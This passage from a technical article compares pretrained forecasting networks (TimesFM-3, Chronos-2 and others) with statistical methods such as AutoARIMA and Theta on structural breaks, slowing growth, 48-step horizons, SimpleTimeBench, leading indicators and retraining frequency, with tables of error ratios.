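| Slowing growth, 96 | 1.66 | 0.82 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| Slowing growth, 200 | 0.92 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

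Every method makes large errors on the drifting series because chance movements accumulate. With 24 values, repeating the last one works best. The true drift is 0.3 units per step, but an estimate from 23 changes has a standard error of about 1.1. With 200 values, AutoARIMA and the average of the three statistical methods do best, and TimesFM-3 is 2% behind.

After a break, TimesFM-3's error is 4% to 5% lower than that of AutoETS, the best statistical method, when the history has 48 or 96 values. With 24 or 200 values, TimesFM-3 has no lead. Long histories contain 60 values after the break, so even a method that adapts slowly has time to reach the new level. When the researchers drew the size of the break at random, TimesFM-3's advantage over AutoARIMA seemed slightly larger for larger breaks, but chance could explain this.

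Theta has trouble with breaks because it fits a straight line to the whole history. A jump of 20 units after 70% of the history makes that line rise by about 25 units from start to end. Theta continues the trend at half its slope, so after a 24-month history its forecast for the 12th month ahead is about 6 units too high. With a 200-month history, the line's rise is spread over more months, so the same forecast is less than one unit too high.

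TimesFM-3's advantage is clearer in the predicted ranges. After a break, the statistical methods' 80% ranges contained 97% to almost 100% of the outcomes, so they were far too wide. TimesFM-3's ranges were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89%. The statistical methods' ranges are too wide because these methods treat the jump as ordinary noise when they estimate the variance. In 24 months of data, a jump of 20 adds about 20²/23 ≈ 17 to the estimated variance of the monthly changes, which would otherwise be about 8.

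When growth slows, the methods rank differently at each history length. With 96 values, the underlying curve rises from 186 to 194 over the forecast period. Continuing the average growth of the whole history would give 207, and repeating the last value gives 186. Theta does best here, partly by luck, because it uses half the past slope, which is about one unit per step and matches the growth at the end of the history. With 24 values, half the slope is much too low, and with 200 values it is too high because growth has nearly stopped.

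TimesFM-3 is clearly best only with 48 values of history. In every version of the experiment with randomly drawn parameters, its largest error relative to the best method came from series with slowing growth and 96 values of history. At that length, its forecasts reflect the slowdown better than those of AutoETS and AutoARIMA, but not reliably enough to make it the best choice.

### How recent the break is

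Sprangers and colleagues varied the position of a break while keeping everything else the same. They simulated monthly seasonal series of 144 values and made copies with a single jump of three standard deviations at a chosen point. They forecast the last 18 values of both versions with seasonal naive, AutoETS and an NHITS network that used the preceding 18 values as inputs.

Seasonal naive was affected only by breaks within the last 12 months, because it uses no older values. NHITS was almost unaffected by breaks outside its 18-month window but did much worse when a break fell inside it. AutoETS lost a little accuracy from any break at least six months old, since it fits the whole history, but it handled a six-month-old break far better than the other two methods.

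This result is a reason not to assume that a network adapts to breaks better than a small model. The NHITS network had a short input window, which limited the effect of old breaks but left it little information about recent ones. A longer window gives a network more values with which to recognise a break, but also keeps old breaks in its inputs for longer.

### Forecasts 48 steps ahead

Ebrahim and colleagues also extended the forecast period from 12 steps to 48, or four years of monthly data. They generated the nine processes again and tested TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 alongside the original methods. On the S-shaped process with 200 values of history, growth had almost stopped before the forecast began, so the correct forecast was nearly flat, just below 200.

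All three pretrained models predicted a fall, and by step 48 their average forecasts were 146 for Chronos-2, 128 for TimesFM-3 and 98 for TimesFM-2.5. The last column of the table shows MASE on these series. The other columns cover the remaining eight processes and show the highest ratio of each method's error to the best method's error, so lower numbers mean milder failures.

| Method | Worst ratio, steps 1–12 | Steps 13–24 | Steps 25–48 | MASE after growth levelled off |
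|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 8.37 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.42 | 1.59 | 1.77 | 12.22 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 3.33 | 5.30 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.11 | 1.60 | 1.41 | 2.51 |
| AutoETS | 3.49 | 2.17 | 1.67 | 2.35 |
| Theta | 4.65 | 3.66 | 6.27 | 2.73 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 2.92 | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.22 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.66 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.11 |

The researchers could not establish why the pretrained models predicted a fall. The models may pull forecasts towards the historical mean, which was only about 66 because these series spent most of their history at low values. All three forecasts moved from the plateau towards that mean.

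TimesFM-3's reliability over short horizons also weakened on the other processes. Over steps 25–48, AutoARIMA's worst failure was milder than any other method's, though TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method at the median, with a ratio of 1.06 against AutoARIMA's 1.09.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that networks do relatively better at longer horizons, because the networks in the M3 and M4 comparisons had trained on the collection they were forecasting. The longest horizon in those comparisons was usually 18 months, and the networks could learn how such series tend to develop over that period. A pretrained model has not learned this about a new collection, and errors in its assumptions about long-term behaviour affect the forecast more at longer horizons.

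### Simple patterns in SimpleTimeBench

Other tests also found a pull towards the historical mean. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduced SimpleTimeBench, whose 28 processes include straight lines, exponential growth, regular waves, waves that change over time, pure noise and random walks. The researchers generated 1,024 series from each process and tested how well the pretrained networks Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai forecast 48 values from the previous 208.

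A forecast falls short if it lies on the same side of the outcome as the historical mean. For example, if the mean is 100 and the outcome is 140, a forecast of 139 falls short and one of 141 does not. An unbiased method would fall short about half the time. On trends and waves, Toto's forecasts fell short 66% of the time on average, Chronos-2's 69% and Moirai's 80%.

This measure counts small and large shortfalls equally. On straight lines, Chronos-2 fell short 98% of the time, but its error was only 1% of the error from forecasting the historical mean, so it had no practical difficulty with steady trends.

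Exponential growth was a larger problem for Chronos-2. Its forecasts were too low 92% of the time, and the actual values changed almost twice as much from step to step as the forecasts did. Its error was still only 37% of the error from repeating the last value, so it predicted growth, but too little. On waves whose frequency kept changing, it was slightly less accurate than the historical mean.

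Ghoroghchian and colleagues then fine-tuned Chronos-2 by training it further on some of the processes. Fine-tuning on exponential series alone improved its percentage error and its measures of growth by more than 50%. Rescaling therefore makes exponential growth harder for the network to forecast but not impossible, and the original training data probably contained too few examples of it.

Fine-tuning on all 28 processes together helped much less. The median improvement was 4.6% in percentage error and 1.4% relative to simple baselines, and gains on some processes came with losses on others. The researchers suspect that the network's structure limits how many of these patterns it can learn at once, but say longer or different training might help. They did not fine-tune the other networks or test TimesFM-3.

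### Leading indicators

A change in one series may appear earlier in another. For instance, a river can rise upstream several hours before it rises downstream. A network that takes both series as input could use the upstream rise to forecast the downstream one, but a standard ARIMA model of the downstream flow could not.

SimpleTimeBench tests this ability with a second series that is an exact copy of the target, moved 48 steps earlier, so it already contains all 48 values that the network has to forecast. Chronos-2 almost entirely ignored this series on random walks, where the target's own past gives no useful information beyond its last value. Adding the second series reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last value.

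Chronos-2 has difficulty detecting that one series follows another by 48 steps. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues instead gave it the future values of an identical series, aligned in time with the target, its forecasts were nearly perfect, so it can use information such as planned prices for the months being forecast. Fine-tuning on series with leading indicators improved accuracy by 17% to 24%, depending on the measure.

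The researchers also used hourly flows at two points about 14 hours apart on the Delaware River. They compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, the linear model from the dispute over transformers, which here had 840 parameters. Adding the upstream flow lowered DLinear's MASE by 24%, from 8.82 to 6.69, and Chronos-2's by 6%, from 7.16 to 6.74. Chronos-2 gained less but ended up almost as accurate as DLinear because its forecasts without the upstream flow were better.

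### When to retrain a pooled model

A pooled model with fixed weights still receives the latest values as inputs, so its forecasts can follow a change in level. Retraining matters more when the relationship between past and future values changes, for example if a retailer's promotions start to have a different effect.

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested how quickly pooled models become outdated. The experiment covered ten models, including a pooled linear regression, boosted trees and five types of network. It used 28,298 daily series from the M5 competition and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Over a one-year test period, Zanotti retrained the models on schedules ranging from weekly to never.

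For most models, skipping retraining for the whole year raised the error of point forecasts by less than 5%. On the weekly data, retraining less often improved accuracy. Predicted ranges were more sensitive to how often the models were retrained. On the M5 data, they became steadily less accurate as the time between retraining grew, although the loss was negligible when that time was short. A retailer that uses the ranges to set safety stock may therefore need to retrain more often than one that uses only point forecasts.

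In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), pooled models often kept their accuracy over a wide range of retraining intervals, and their forecasts remained stable from one update to the next. Per-series models had a sharper trade-off between accuracy and stability. The paper attributes the difference to learning across series, which makes a model less sensitive to new values in any one series. Retraining periodically instead of continuously can reduce computing costs by up to 75%.

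Per-series models do not always need frequent updates either. Zanotti cites a 2024 finding by Spiliotis and Petropoulos that updating exponential smoothing models less often did not harm their accuracy. Zanotti attributes the pooled models' good results to the stable demand in both collections, so the experiment does not show how soon a pooled model needs retraining after a large shift.

### Shifts in real data

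The first COVID-19 wave is a real example of rapid growth that slowed at different times in different places. One of the collections Montero-Manso and Hyndman used contains cumulative deaths in 56 regions over the 90 days from 22 January 2020. A pooled linear autoregression forecast the last 14 days more accurately than the per-series methods, including AutoARIMA.

A region early in the wave has no data of its own on how growth slows, but a pooled model can learn from regions where the wave began earlier. The pooled model was linear, so pooling alone could produce this advantage. However, choosing a suitable memory would have been difficult during the outbreak. The regions also went through the same event, whereas a mixed collection may contain no comparable examples.

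AutoARIMA had the lowest average error on the American macroeconomic series from 2025 and 2026. TimesFM-2.5 had the lowest median MASE of all the methods, 0.404, but its average was higher than that of every other method except seasonal naive, because it forecast most series well and a few very badly.

AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3 were more evenly matched in their predicted ranges. Ebrahim and colleagues found that AutoARIMA's 80% ranges contained 91% of the outcomes and TimesFM-3's contained 84%. The two models' quantile losses were almost equal, at 0.241 and 0.242, and TiRex had the lowest, at 0.229.
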